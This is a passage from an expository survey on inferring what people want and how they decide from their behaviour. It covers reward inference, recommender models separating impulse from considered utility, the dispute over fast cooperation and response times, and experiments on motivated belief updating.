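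An observer could test the assumption that people plan the same way in different tasks by paying them for known results in two kinds of task, then checking whether the planner learned in one predicts their choices in the other. The assumption would probably fail where emotion matters. For example, someone who reasons well in a quiz about lead with cash rewards may reason differently after seeing a picture of a sick child. Choices alone cannot test the assumption that people are close to optimal. Known rewards would show whether they are, but only if the observer is right that the person wanted the cash.

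### How errors in the model damage the result

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about a person's options. A customer may buy an expensive filter because the shop has sold out of cheap ones, and an observer who doesn't know this may conclude that the customer likes expensive filters. In the most extreme case, the observer becomes confident that the person wants the opposite of what they really want. Some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer could choose to risk the less harmful ones.

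A bias can make a person's choices more informative about what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist. But an observer who mistakes a bias for random error can do much worse than one who models the bias correctly.

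Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold, better models of people are worth having even if they are imperfect, but an observer who has only the person's choices cannot be sure that the assumptions hold.

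Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect a bias. Suppose a reader repeatedly chooses between two news sites, where 40% of the articles on one and 20% on the other are good. The reader recognizes every good article but also mistakes half of the bad ones for good, so 70% and 60% of the articles seem good. An unbiased reader of sites where 70% and 60% of the articles really were good would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the observer watched. For the bias to be undetectable, both readers must start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way, and the observer must not know how good the articles are.

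Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene. The surer a reader with confirmation bias is that a site is good, the more likely they are to mistake its bad articles for good ones. To test for this bias, the observer makes the reader's favorite site deliver only bad articles for a while. An unbiased reader eventually leaves, but a biased reader who was confident enough at the start will probably stay. The paper gives a formula for how many bad articles the test needs, based on the reader's initial confidence.

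The test can miss a bias that does not depend on belief. A reader who overlooks some good articles but never mistakes a bad one for good will respond to a run of bad articles just as an unbiased reader does. The test also does not prove that someone who stays has misjudged the articles, since they may be loyal to the site for another reason. The observer could check this by asking the reader to rate each article. If the reader rates the bad ones correctly and stays anyway, the model's explanation is wrong. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

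### Impulse and considered choice on online platforms

Online platforms record far more choices than any laboratory, but those choices are similarly hard to interpret. A long session may mean that the user enjoyed it or that they couldn't stop. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, because these are frequent and easy to predict.

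Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and take the wishes of system 2 to be what the user really wants. (Psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems, but the model needs only two sources of behavior.)

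After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, and once it has had enough it gets nothing more from the session. The user can't necessarily leave at that point, because each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see another. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are:

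- items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here are two users for whom v is 4 and W is 1.

| | Lasting interest, weak impulse | Brief interest, strong impulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items per session | 6 | 6 |
| Net value of a session | 14 | 2 |

Swapping p and q does not change the probability of any session length, so we could not tell these users apart even with a complete record of session lengths. If the platform makes its content more compelling for the second user, that user's sessions grow to about eight items, which looks like a success. If they grow longer than that, visiting leaves the user worse off than staying away, and the user stops coming.

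Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence. In a survey after each session, the first user's average satisfaction should keep rising with session length, while the second user's should fall once sessions exceed about four items. A suggested break should have little effect on someone who is still interested but let someone acting only on impulse stop. The platform could also check whether the number of visitors falls as sessions get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must already have some idea of how a break or autoplay affects p and q, and cannot get this from the data alone.

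In the model, a user becomes more likely to leave as a session goes on if p and q stay constant. For both users in the table, the chance of leaving rises from 10% after the first item toward 20%. If the same user became *less* likely to leave the longer they stayed, the model would be wrong about that user. But no observation could refute the decision to count system 2's wishes as the user's real ones, because that is a judgment about what is good for the user.

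Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings to separate the two influences. In their model, each film has an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value for each user, and both choices and ratings are weighted averages of the two. To separate the two values, they assume that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices, since people tend to reflect more when they rate something.

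No record of choices and ratings could show that this assumption is false. If we swap the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" along with their weights, the model predicts the same choices and ratings, so only the assumption determines which label goes where. Asking people months later which films they were glad to have seen would provide some outside evidence. Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on real ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate what users saw and chose. They also assumed that temptation had no influence on those ratings, so the test could not check whether the model separated enrichment from temptation correctly.

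### Using return visits to find what people value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when users come back and ignore what they do during a session. They argue that a useful session gives people a lasting reason to return, while a merely compelling one draws them back for only a short time.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is a constant μ plus a contribution from every earlier visit. A visit that took place s units of time ago contributes:

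- α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of utility. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that each effect directly triggers, and they depend on how well the session's content matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes. The rates β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the effects fade. The identifying assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is greater than β₂. In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a week, the effect of impulse halves in about 29 hours and the effect of utility halves in about five days.

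A sum of two exponential curves with different decay rates can be split into those curves in only one way. Agarwal and colleagues use this fact to prove that enough visits would determine both sets of tastes, under further conditions. The platform must know the relevant features of each item and show content varied enough to reveal every dimension of taste. It must also choose that content independently of the user's earlier pattern of visits. A platform can check this last condition in its own records, and would violate it by personalizing content based on visit history.

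All the tests used data generated by the model itself. The estimates became more accurate with more data, but when impulse and utility faded at the same rate, the method could not separate the tastes. Accuracy improved sharply as the rates moved apart. Those comparisons used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who visited ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce as much data, so a platform would have to pool data from many people and assume their tastes were alike.

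With enough data, a recommender based on the estimated utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. A recommender that maximized engagement achieved little more than half as much when impulsive and considered tastes conflicted even slightly. The simulation shows what a platform could gain if the model were true, but it isn't evidence that people behave as the model assumes.

The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption. If a habit that people regret keeps bringing them back for months, the method will count it as useful and recommend more of the same. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behavior, and cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. Detecting the mistake would require evidence other than return visits, which would look the same whether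 the slow effect was utility or a regretted habit. One example would be users paying for software to block the content that the method rated most useful.

The method would be even less reliable for distinguishing inference from affect. A customer who fears lead may keep returning to the filter company's website for months, while one persuaded by the laboratory result may buy a filter and never come back.

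## Response times as evidence of intuition or deliberation

Psychologists have long used the time a person takes to make a choice as a clue to how they made it. In many theories, intuition is quick and effortless while deliberation is slow and effortful, so a quick purchase looks more intuitive than a slow one. This distinction only partly matches the one between affect and inference, because a chess player can see a good move at once without any emotion, and a worried customer can agonize over a filter for a week. Still, response times would help to separate affect from inference if they could show whether someone had weighed the evidence at all.

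### From a sign back to a process

Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process occurred because one has observed a sign that it often produces. Bayes' rule shows what the conclusion depends on:

- P(intuitive | fast) = P(fast | intuitive) × P(intuitive) / P(fast)

Suppose 80% of intuitive filter purchases are fast, compared with 40% of deliberate ones, and 20% of all purchases are intuitive. Of 1,000 purchases, 200 are intuitive, and 160 of those are fast. The other 800 are deliberate, and 320 of those are fast. So 160 of the 480 fast purchases, or one in three, are intuitive. If half of all purchases were intuitive, two in three fast purchases would be. The 80% is the same in both cases, so the company cannot interpret a fast purchase from that figure alone.

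The 80% and 40% figures may also be due entirely to how clear customers' preferences were, rather than to the speed of the two processes. Suppose that, whichever process is at work, 90% of purchases are fast when the customer clearly wants the filter and 30% are fast when it is a close call. If five in six intuitive purchases but only one in six deliberate ones involve a clear preference, the shares of fast purchases are 80% and 40%. In this case, once the company knows how clear a customer's preference was, speed provides no further evidence about the process. For another product, deliberate buyers might have the clearer preferences, and a fast purchase would then be evidence of deliberation.

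### The dispute over fast cooperation

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak relied partly on response times in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), which reports ten studies of economic games. In their main game, each of four strangers receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each person gets back only half of their own contribution. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each person earns more by contributing nothing. People who decided quickly contributed more, and Rand, Greene and Nowak took this as a sign that people are intuitively cooperative and become selfish on reflection.

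Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) offered a simpler explanation in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. People choose quickly between options they value very differently and slowly between options they value about equally. Generous choices will therefore be fast when an experiment makes generosity attractive enough that many people strongly prefer it, and selfish choices will be fast when it makes generosity expensive.

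Krajbich and colleagues first tested this with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Each of 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division. They chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the typical selfish choice took 2,822 milliseconds, compared with 3,100 for the typical generous one. This difference was statistically significant and might suggest that selfishness is intuitive, but the more often a person chose selfishly, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones. For people who chose each option about half the time, the gap was close to zero. Krajbich and colleagues then estimated how much each person valued the other's money, and from this calculated how strongly the person preferred one division to the other in each trial. Among choices with equally strong preferences, they found no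 difference in speed between selfish and generous ones.

Data on patience showed the same pattern. Forty-one people each made 216 choices between $25 at once and a larger sum later. The original researchers had balanced the offers so that people took the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long (1,169 and 1,229 milliseconds). Krajbich and colleagues then kept only the 140 offers in which the delayed sum would be worth less than $25 to a person of typical patience. In this subset, people chose the immediate money 68% of the time, and they did so significantly faster than they chose the delayed sum (1,152 milliseconds compared with 1,257). A researcher who ran only these trials might have concluded that impatience is intuitive. The difference again disappeared when the analysis accounted for strength of preference.

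Finally, they repeated the public-goods game with three different returns. All 175 students started each round with 40 units and made one decision at each return.

| Return to each member per unit contributed | Net cost to a person who contributes all 40 | Average contribution | Faster half contributed | Slower half contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 28 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 game) | 20 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
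| 0.9 | 4 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster decisions were more generous only when giving was cheap. At the original return, the difference was not statistically significant, and when giving was expensive, slower decisions were more generous. If quick responses expressed a cooperative intuition, the faster half should have given more regardless of the cost.

The dictator game provides weaker evidence than the public-goods game, because 25 people are too few to rule out a small difference in speed. Even a perfect control for strength of preference would not show where the preferences come from. One person may value generosity out of sympathy and another after thinking about fairness, and both would choose quickly if their preference was strong.

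### How a single process produces both patterns

Evidence-accumulation models explain why close choices take longer. In these models, the mind keeps a running total of reasons for and against, and chooses when the total is large enough. Here is a simple version for the dictator game:

1. The total starts at zero.
2. At each step, the person considers some aspect of the choice, and the total moves up by one if it favors generosity or down by one if it favors selfishness.
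3. The person chooses generously if the total reaches +5 and selfishly if it reaches −5.
4. The decision time is the number of steps taken.

When the options are evenly matched, each step is equally likely to go either way, and the walk takes 25 steps on average. When 80% of steps favor one option, it takes about eight, and the person almost always chooses that option. In this model, the average time for a given strength of preference is the same whichever option the person chooses. An experimenter might, however, mix different kinds of trial.

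| Trials in the experiment | Selfish choices | Average steps, selfish | Average steps, generous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half strongly favor selfishness, half are even | 75% | 14 | 25 |
| A quarter strongly favor each option, half are even | 50% | 17 | 17 |
| Half strongly favor generosity, half are even | 25% | 25 | 14 |

The first row resembles the dictator game, and the other two show how a different choice of trials would remove or reverse the result. The same mental process operates in all three rows.

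The model's limits and starting point can also vary. Someone in a hurry might stop at ±2 instead of ±5. Someone inclined toward generosity might start at +1. They would then choose generously in 60% of evenly matched trials with the wide limits and 75% with the narrow ones, so time pressure would increase generosity even though only one process was at work. We could call the head start an intuition, but it would be a setting of that process rather than a separate process.

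### What happened when researchers imposed time pressure

Besides comparing natural differences in speed, Rand, Greene and Nowak ran some studies in which they told a random half of the participants to decide within ten seconds and the rest to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried participants gave more. Krajbich and colleagues say their own argument doesn't directly address such experiments, where the researcher controls the time.

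The researcher's control was incomplete, however, because many participants missed the deadline and the original analysis left them out. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. In the time-pressure group, 66% missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the group told to wait answered too soon. Among people who followed the instructions, the time-pressure group gave 10.4 percentage points more than the other group. When the analysis included everyone, the time-pressure group gave 0.4 points less, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

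Excluding slow participants can make time pressure seem to affect giving when it doesn't. Suppose half of all participants are naturally quick and give 60%, half are naturally slow and give 40%, and the instructions change nobody's contribution. With everyone included, each group gives 50% on average. If the researcher drops the slow people from the time-pressure group only, that group's average rises to 60%, and time pressure appears to increase giving by ten percentage points.

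Including everyone in the analysis can understate the effect of a treatment that many people fail to follow, but the instruction did speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the time-pressure group took about half as long as the other group, or less. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that if time pressure made those who met the deadline more generous, it must also have made those who missed it less generous, and nobody has shown that it did.

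Other studies disagree about whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand's review *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) pooled 67 studies that encouraged intuition in several ways, and found that doing so increased cooperation in games where selfishness always earned the most. Bouwmeester and colleagues reported the review's estimate for the time-pressure studies as 4.3 points among participants who complied and 1.3 among all participants. Isler, Maule and Starmer also reported support for intuitive cooperation from redesigned experiments in *Improved tests support the social heuristics hypothesis*. However, *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies of giving with more than 12,000 people and found an overall effect very close to zero. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics*, people with a five-second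 limit contributed slightly less than people who had to wait (6.2 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale).

The largest effects come from a few experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. All the other methods together made a difference of about one point. The 15-point increase may not be evidence that emotion itself raises cooperation, because people told to follow their emotions may infer that the experimenter wants them to be kind.

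Haste may also change what people think about. *The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022) tracked which information 304 people looked up before choosing. Under time pressure, people were more selective, and what they looked at first depended on the game and influenced how generous they were. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, time pressure slightly strengthened the link between people's general concern for others and their choices. Narrower limits alone would have weakened that link by making everyone's choices more random. If people in a hurry look first at what matters most to them, a fast choice may come from reasoning about fewer facts.

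### Whether some patterns still need two processes

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied to Krajbich and colleagues in a commentary. They agreed that a fast response need not be intuitive, and noted that many supporters of two-process theories had already rejected inferring intuition from speed, calling it the "labeling fallacy". In their preferred theory, Type 1 processing starts automatically when a person meets a problem, and Type 2 processing uses working memory and can override the first answer. Type 1 processing tends to be fast, but speed doesn't define it, and either type can give a right or a wrong answer.

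They also argued that some response times are easier to explain with two processes. For example, people might learn that a group has 995 nurses and five doctors, then read a description of one member, Paul, that makes him sound like a doctor. Most people answer "doctor". In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic that the commentary cites, people took about five seconds longer to give the answer that fitted the stereotype when the numbers favored the other answer. They were also slower when they gave the answer that fitted the numbers. The experiment compares problems with and without a conflict between the stereotype and the numbers, so nobody has to label an answer as intuitive.

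An accumulation model also predicts that conflict slows people down. With moderate numbers, such as 700 and 300, conflict slowed stereotypical answers less than it did with extreme numbers, but people who followed the numbers took equally long in both cases. This result is harder to explain with such a model, because in the simple walk described above, changing the evidence should change the time for both answers.

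Pennycook and colleagues explain this with three stages. The problem first brings one or more answers to mind, the person may then notice that the answers conflict, and noticing the conflict starts deliberation. People are less likely to notice the conflict when the numbers are moderate, so more of them give the stereotypical answer quickly. Those who follow the numbers must first suppress the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. A single process in which some people overlook the numbers could explain the quick stereotypical answers, but it would need another assumption to explain why the other answers took no longer. The result therefore counts against the simplest accumulation model, though more elaborate models may fit it, including one that combines accumulation with two processes.

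*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) keeps a distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects two common assumptions about it. The first is exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can produce certain answers. De Neys finds no solid evidence for this in research on logic, morality or cooperation. The second concerns how people switch to deliberation. De Neys argues that existing accounts of the switch fail because they presuppose exclusivity. If only deliberation could produce the correct answer, a person would already have to be deliberating to discover that their first answer conflicted with it. If intuition can produce either answer, then we can't tell from someone's choice alone whether they deliberated, even when one option is clearly more logical.

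### Comparing models under two instructions

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether people use a different method when they decide at a different speed. They told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 others to decide consciously and take their time. Everyone then made 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was displayed, and rated their confidence in each choice.

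In one of the tasks, the forecasts were as follows.

| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 87% | good | good |
| 87% | good | bad |
| 76% | bad | good |
| 60% | bad | good |

Forst and Glöckner compared three step-by-step strategies with a network model:

- **Take the best.** Go down the list to the first expert who favors one stock. The second expert favors A, so choose A.
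- **Equal weights.** Count the good forecasts. B has three and A has two, so choose B.
- **Weighted adding.** Weight each forecast by how far the expert's accuracy exceeds chance. Where the experts disagree, A gets 37 points and B gets 26 + 10 = 36, so choose A.
- **Parallel constraint satisfaction.** Treat the experts and the stocks as points in a network that strengthen or weaken each other until the network settles, then choose the stock with the higher activation.

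When a stock gains activation in the network, it also strengthens the experts who favor it, so the evidence looks increasingly one-sided as the decision forms. The model predicts longer decisions when the network needs more rounds to settle, and greater confidence when the two stocks' final activations differ more. Weighted adding requires the same number of calculations in every task, so it predicts equal decision times.

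The instructions worked, in that people told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and described their strategy as more conscious. They also agreed slightly more often with the statistically best answer (91% compared with 87%). Yet the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.288). The network model, in one of two versions, best fitted 59% of all participants, weighted adding fitted 28%, and the two simpler strategies fitted 13%. The network model also predicted response times and confidence better among those told to deliberate. If deliberation had replaced an automatic process with step-by-step calculation, the model should have predicted them worse in that group.

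Choices alone would hardly have distinguished these strategies, because each predicted more than 80% of them. Confidence ratings did not separate the network from weighted adding either, since a person's ratings correlated on average at 0.33 with the network's predictions and 0.35 with those of weighted adding. Decision times did separate the two, because they correlated at 0.25 with the network's predictions, while weighted adding predicted no variation in them. Requiring a model to fit all three measures leaves less room for one error to offset another, which is how rival accounts of a person remain plausible when an observer sees only their choices.

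The result is weaker evidence for a single process than the paper's title suggests. A nonsignificant difference does not show that the groups were alike, and the study had the power to detect only a medium-sized or larger shift. Weighted adding fitted 33% of those told to deliberate and 24% of those told to be intuitive, a difference in the direction that a two-process theory predicts. Forst and Glöckner say that their findings do not justify the general conclusion that both kinds of decision rely on the same process. They did not test accumulation models, and tasks that require more effort might involve other processes. In an earlier eye-tracking study they cite, people told to calculate weighted sums looked at the information for unusually long periods, while people told to deliberate mainly double-checked it. People can therefore calculate step by step, but telling them to think carefully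 may not make them do so.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a process. If deliberation means running the same network for longer with better settings, some theorists will speak of two modes and others of one mechanism. For someone studying persuasion, this distinction matters less than whether the person was responding to the evidence. Most of Forst and Glöckner's intuitive participants were responding to it. They combined four forecasts in under six seconds and usually reached the statistically best answer, so their quick choices were a form of inference.

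### Response times after a persuasive message

The filter company could jointly fit an accumulation model to its customers' choices and response times. Suppose a customer is undecided under the old message, and their total moves toward +5 for buying or −5 for declining. A new message could change this process in several ways.

| Effect of the new message | Buy | Average steps before buying | Average steps before declining |
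| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% of considerations favor buying | 88% | 19 | 19 |
| The customer stops at ±3 instead of ±5 | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| The total starts at +2 | 70% | 17 | 30 |

If the model were correct, the company could tell all four rows apart by measuring purchase rates and response times, with separate times for buyers and nonbuyers. It would need both measures because purchase rates alone would not show that the message in the third row had any effect, and average times alone could not distinguish a stronger case for buying from a small reduction in caution. The company would also have to subtract the time people spend reading. Otherwise, a frightening picture would seem to speed up decisions compared with a page of laboratory results, just because it takes less time to look at.

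Even then, the company would have identified a part of the model, not an emotion or a belief. Fear might make a customer less cautious, but so might a deadline or boredom. In the second row, the customer may think lead is more likely, or may only fear it more. Either would produce the same choices at the same speed, just as the two formulas for Dana's purchases produce the same choices. To tell which it is, the company would have to measure what the customer believes.

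## Belief-updating experiments that separate evidence from motive

Even if the filter company measures its customers' beliefs before and after a message, it still has to work out why those beliefs changed. A customer may accept the laboratory result because it is good evidence, or partly because they want it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Researchers have had most success separating these reasons when they could choose a message that the two kinds of reasoner would respond to differently.

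### Why disagreement does not reveal a motive

Suppose Mara and Tom both think there is a 50% chance of lead in their town's water, and both read the company's report that a laboratory found some. Mara thinks the company would publish such a report in 80% of towns with lead and 20% of towns without it. Tom suspects that the company invents results, mostly where honest tests keep finding nothing, so he puts the figures at 30% and 60%. Bayes' rule says how each of them should update:

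- new odds of lead = old odds × P(report | lead) / P(report | no lead)

Mara's odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 80%, while Tom's fall from 1 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. The same report has shifted their beliefs in opposite directions, although each has reasoned correctly from a different view of the source.

Different prior beliefs can also lead to different levels of trust. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to be competent (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). After it reports lead, someone who thought lead 90% likely should put the chance that the laboratory is competent at 62%, while someone who thought lead 10% likely should put it at 26%. A researcher who saw only these ratings might conclude that people trust whoever tells them what they want to hear.

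A motive can have exactly the same effect as a different prior belief. If wishful thinking multiplies someone's odds by nine, a person who starts at 50% ends up at 90% and then responds to all further evidence just like a person who had good grounds for 90%. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, call this form of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any experimental design. They add that it does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence will bring the two sides together. A motive that also changes how people treat new evidence is more harmful but easier to detect.

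Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs often fail to detect politically motivated reasoning cleanly. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to all participants but vary whether the conclusion is one their political side would like or dislike. In the other, researchers attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile political source. Both designs work only if changing the conclusion or source affects reasoning solely through political motivation, but the change also affects other things, such as how well the information fits what participants already believe.

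The same three researchers give an example in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). In an earlier experiment, people on the political left rated a test of open-mindedness as more valid after hearing that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and people on the right did the reverse. Each group may have been protecting its identity or doubting a test whose results contradicted its existing beliefs. Ratings of evidence can also be a poor guide to beliefs. In another study they describe, women who drank a lot of coffee were unusually critical of research linking coffee to a disease, but still became considerably more worried that they would get it.

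Researchers can avoid some of these problems by telling participants exactly how reliable a message is. Tappin and colleagues showed 16 political statements to 501 people, each followed by a message of "true" or "false" that was correct two times in three. Someone who thought a statement 50% likely should therefore move to 67% after "true" or 33% after "false". People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct figures, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased. Hill (2017) used a similar method in *Learning Together Slowly* and found that people updated their beliefs about 73% as much as Bayes' rule requires, with a modest bias toward what they already believed.

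Belief-updating experiments have produced mixed results on whether people learn more from good news than from bad. One reason may be that nearly everyone responds too weakly to this kind of information, which can hide a small effect of motive.

### A message that contains no evidence

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the evidence altogether. One question told participants that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each question then had three steps:

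1. The participant gives a median guess, a number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth and Fake News never does. Without naming the source, the computer shows its message, which says that the answer is greater than the guess or less than it.
3. The participant estimates the probability that the message came from True News.

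Participants earned points for accuracy at both stages, which raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

Thaler models the third step with an equation in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

- log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before it + log[P(message | True News) / P(message | Fake News)] + φ × motive

The motive term measures how much more the participant would like the message to be true than false. The parameter φ measures how strongly this preference affects their belief, and is zero for a Bayesian.

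Consider a participant who guesses 60 and then reads "greater than". True News would send this message if the real rate were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the rate were below 60. The participant considers these equally likely, so both probabilities are 1/2 and the middle term, the logarithm of their ratio, is 0. The same holds for "less than", so a Bayesian trusts both messages equally. If the motive term is 0.2 for a welcome message and −0.2 for an unwelcome one, someone who began at 50% will put the probability that the message came from True News at 55% for the welcome message and 45% for the unwelcome one.

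This also controls for several ordinary errors. Some people give new evidence too little weight, and others give their prior belief too much or too little. In the equation, these errors multiply the first or second term by a constant. Because the first term is the same for both messages and the second is zero, none of these errors can make people trust one message more than the other.

People are unlikely to care for its own sake whether a computer picked True News. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little suggests why a motive would still affect that judgment. People have preferences about a few core beliefs, and they distort other beliefs, such as whether a source is accurate, to keep their view of the world consistent.

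Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analyzed 987 people who passed attention checks. The main results come from the 897 who preferred one of the two main American parties. The questions covered nine political topics, including refugees and crime, racial discrimination in hiring, gun laws and climate change, as well as the participant's own performance and three neutral topics. On the political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the results.

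Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. This makes sense if the same motives had already distorted their guesses. Someone who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to guess too high, so the True News message will be "less than" and the Fake News message will be "greater than", the answer they prefer.

Half of the participants could revise their guess after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow a message that suited their party, but the difference nearly disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted the message. Revised guesses also tended to move away from the average, so opinions became more polarized even though the messages contained no information.

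The design depends on participants understanding the task and reporting their true median. A Bayesian who took "Fake News" to mean a source that is right half the time would still trust both messages equally. Thaler tested several other explanations.

| Rival explanation | What we would expect to see | What Thaler found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People gave their average estimate instead of their median | A different effect when beliefs were not lopsided | A similar effect for guesses exactly midway between a person's upper and lower bounds |
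| People misreported guesses to make the second step easier | More accurate guesses in round 1, before they knew about that step | 76.2 points in round 1 and 75.9 later |
| People thought Fake News was biased against their party | Larger revisions after party-friendly messages that they trusted no more than others | No significant difference |
| People were cheering for their party | No further shift toward the party in the revised guess | A further shift |
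| People thought harder about welcome messages | More time spent on them | 14.6 seconds, against 14.8 for unwelcome ones |

Some of these tests are stronger than others. A participant who exaggerates a little more in their party's favor each time they are asked would also shift their guess further. And if reconsidering any question makes people's answers more partisan, they could trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones while spending equal time on both. Thaler acknowledges this possibility but notes that it overlaps with motivated reasoning.

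The experiment also cannot separate φ from the motive. A gap of 9 points could come from strong wishes with little influence or weak wishes with a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes a similar trade-off between planner and reward. Here, however, the product of φ and the motive is identifiable, which is enough to show that something other than evidence affected people's trust.

### Motive among competing explanations

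Evidence outside the laboratory usually has more than one possible explanation. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, examined whether the way people handle this ambiguity affects how much their wishes influence them. Each of 193 students saw two carts, A and B, each holding two urns, X and Y. The computer picked a cart and an urn at random and drew a ball. The student saw the ball's color and estimated the probability that it came from an urn labeled X. In one of the nine problems, the shares of purple balls were as follows.

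| | Urn X | Urn Y | Chance of purple | Probability of X after a purple ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |

The carts are rival explanations of the purple ball. A Bayesian weights each cart according to how well it predicts purple and arrives at a 49% probability of X. A "best-fit" reasoner picks cart B, which predicts purple better, and answers 29%.

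Now suppose the student earns more if the urn is X, and this leads them to overweight X by some factor in all their calculations. With a factor of 1.8, the Bayesian's answer rises from 49% to 63%. To the best-fit reasoner, cart A now seems to fit better than cart B, so they switch carts and their answer jumps from 29% to 83%. The switch happens once the factor exceeds about 1.7, so a small increase in motive can sometimes cause a large change in belief.

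Each student did 27 rounds in which X and Y paid the same and 27 in which X paid more. Qiao used only the equal-pay rounds to classify the students, and found 132 Bayesians, 33 best-fit reasoners and 28 who mostly ignored the ball. The extra pay raised the reported probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among best-fit reasoners and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points among Bayesians. The difference between the two groups was 6.5 points among the 91 students who did the equal-pay rounds first, so the extra pay could not have affected their answers in those rounds.

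The classification is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how many errors they made, the number of best-fit reasoners rose to 63, and the effect among them fell to 4.9 points. Also, in seven of the nine problems, the best-fitting cart makes X less likely than the other cart does. A student who used that cart in the equal-pay rounds and then changed methods for an unrelated reason would probably report higher probabilities in the other rounds, even without a motive.

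Evidence that students switched carts is limited. In the problem above, seven students began close to the best-fit answers, and six of them jumped close to the answers implied by the other cart. But the effect should have been larger in problems where a weaker motive was enough to cause a switch, and the data did not clearly show this. Qiao also points out that distorting the prior probability of X instead of the interpretation of the ball would lead to the same cart choice and answers. The experiment can therefore show that pay influenced what students reported, but not which step it influenced.

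### Many observations without a diagnostic message

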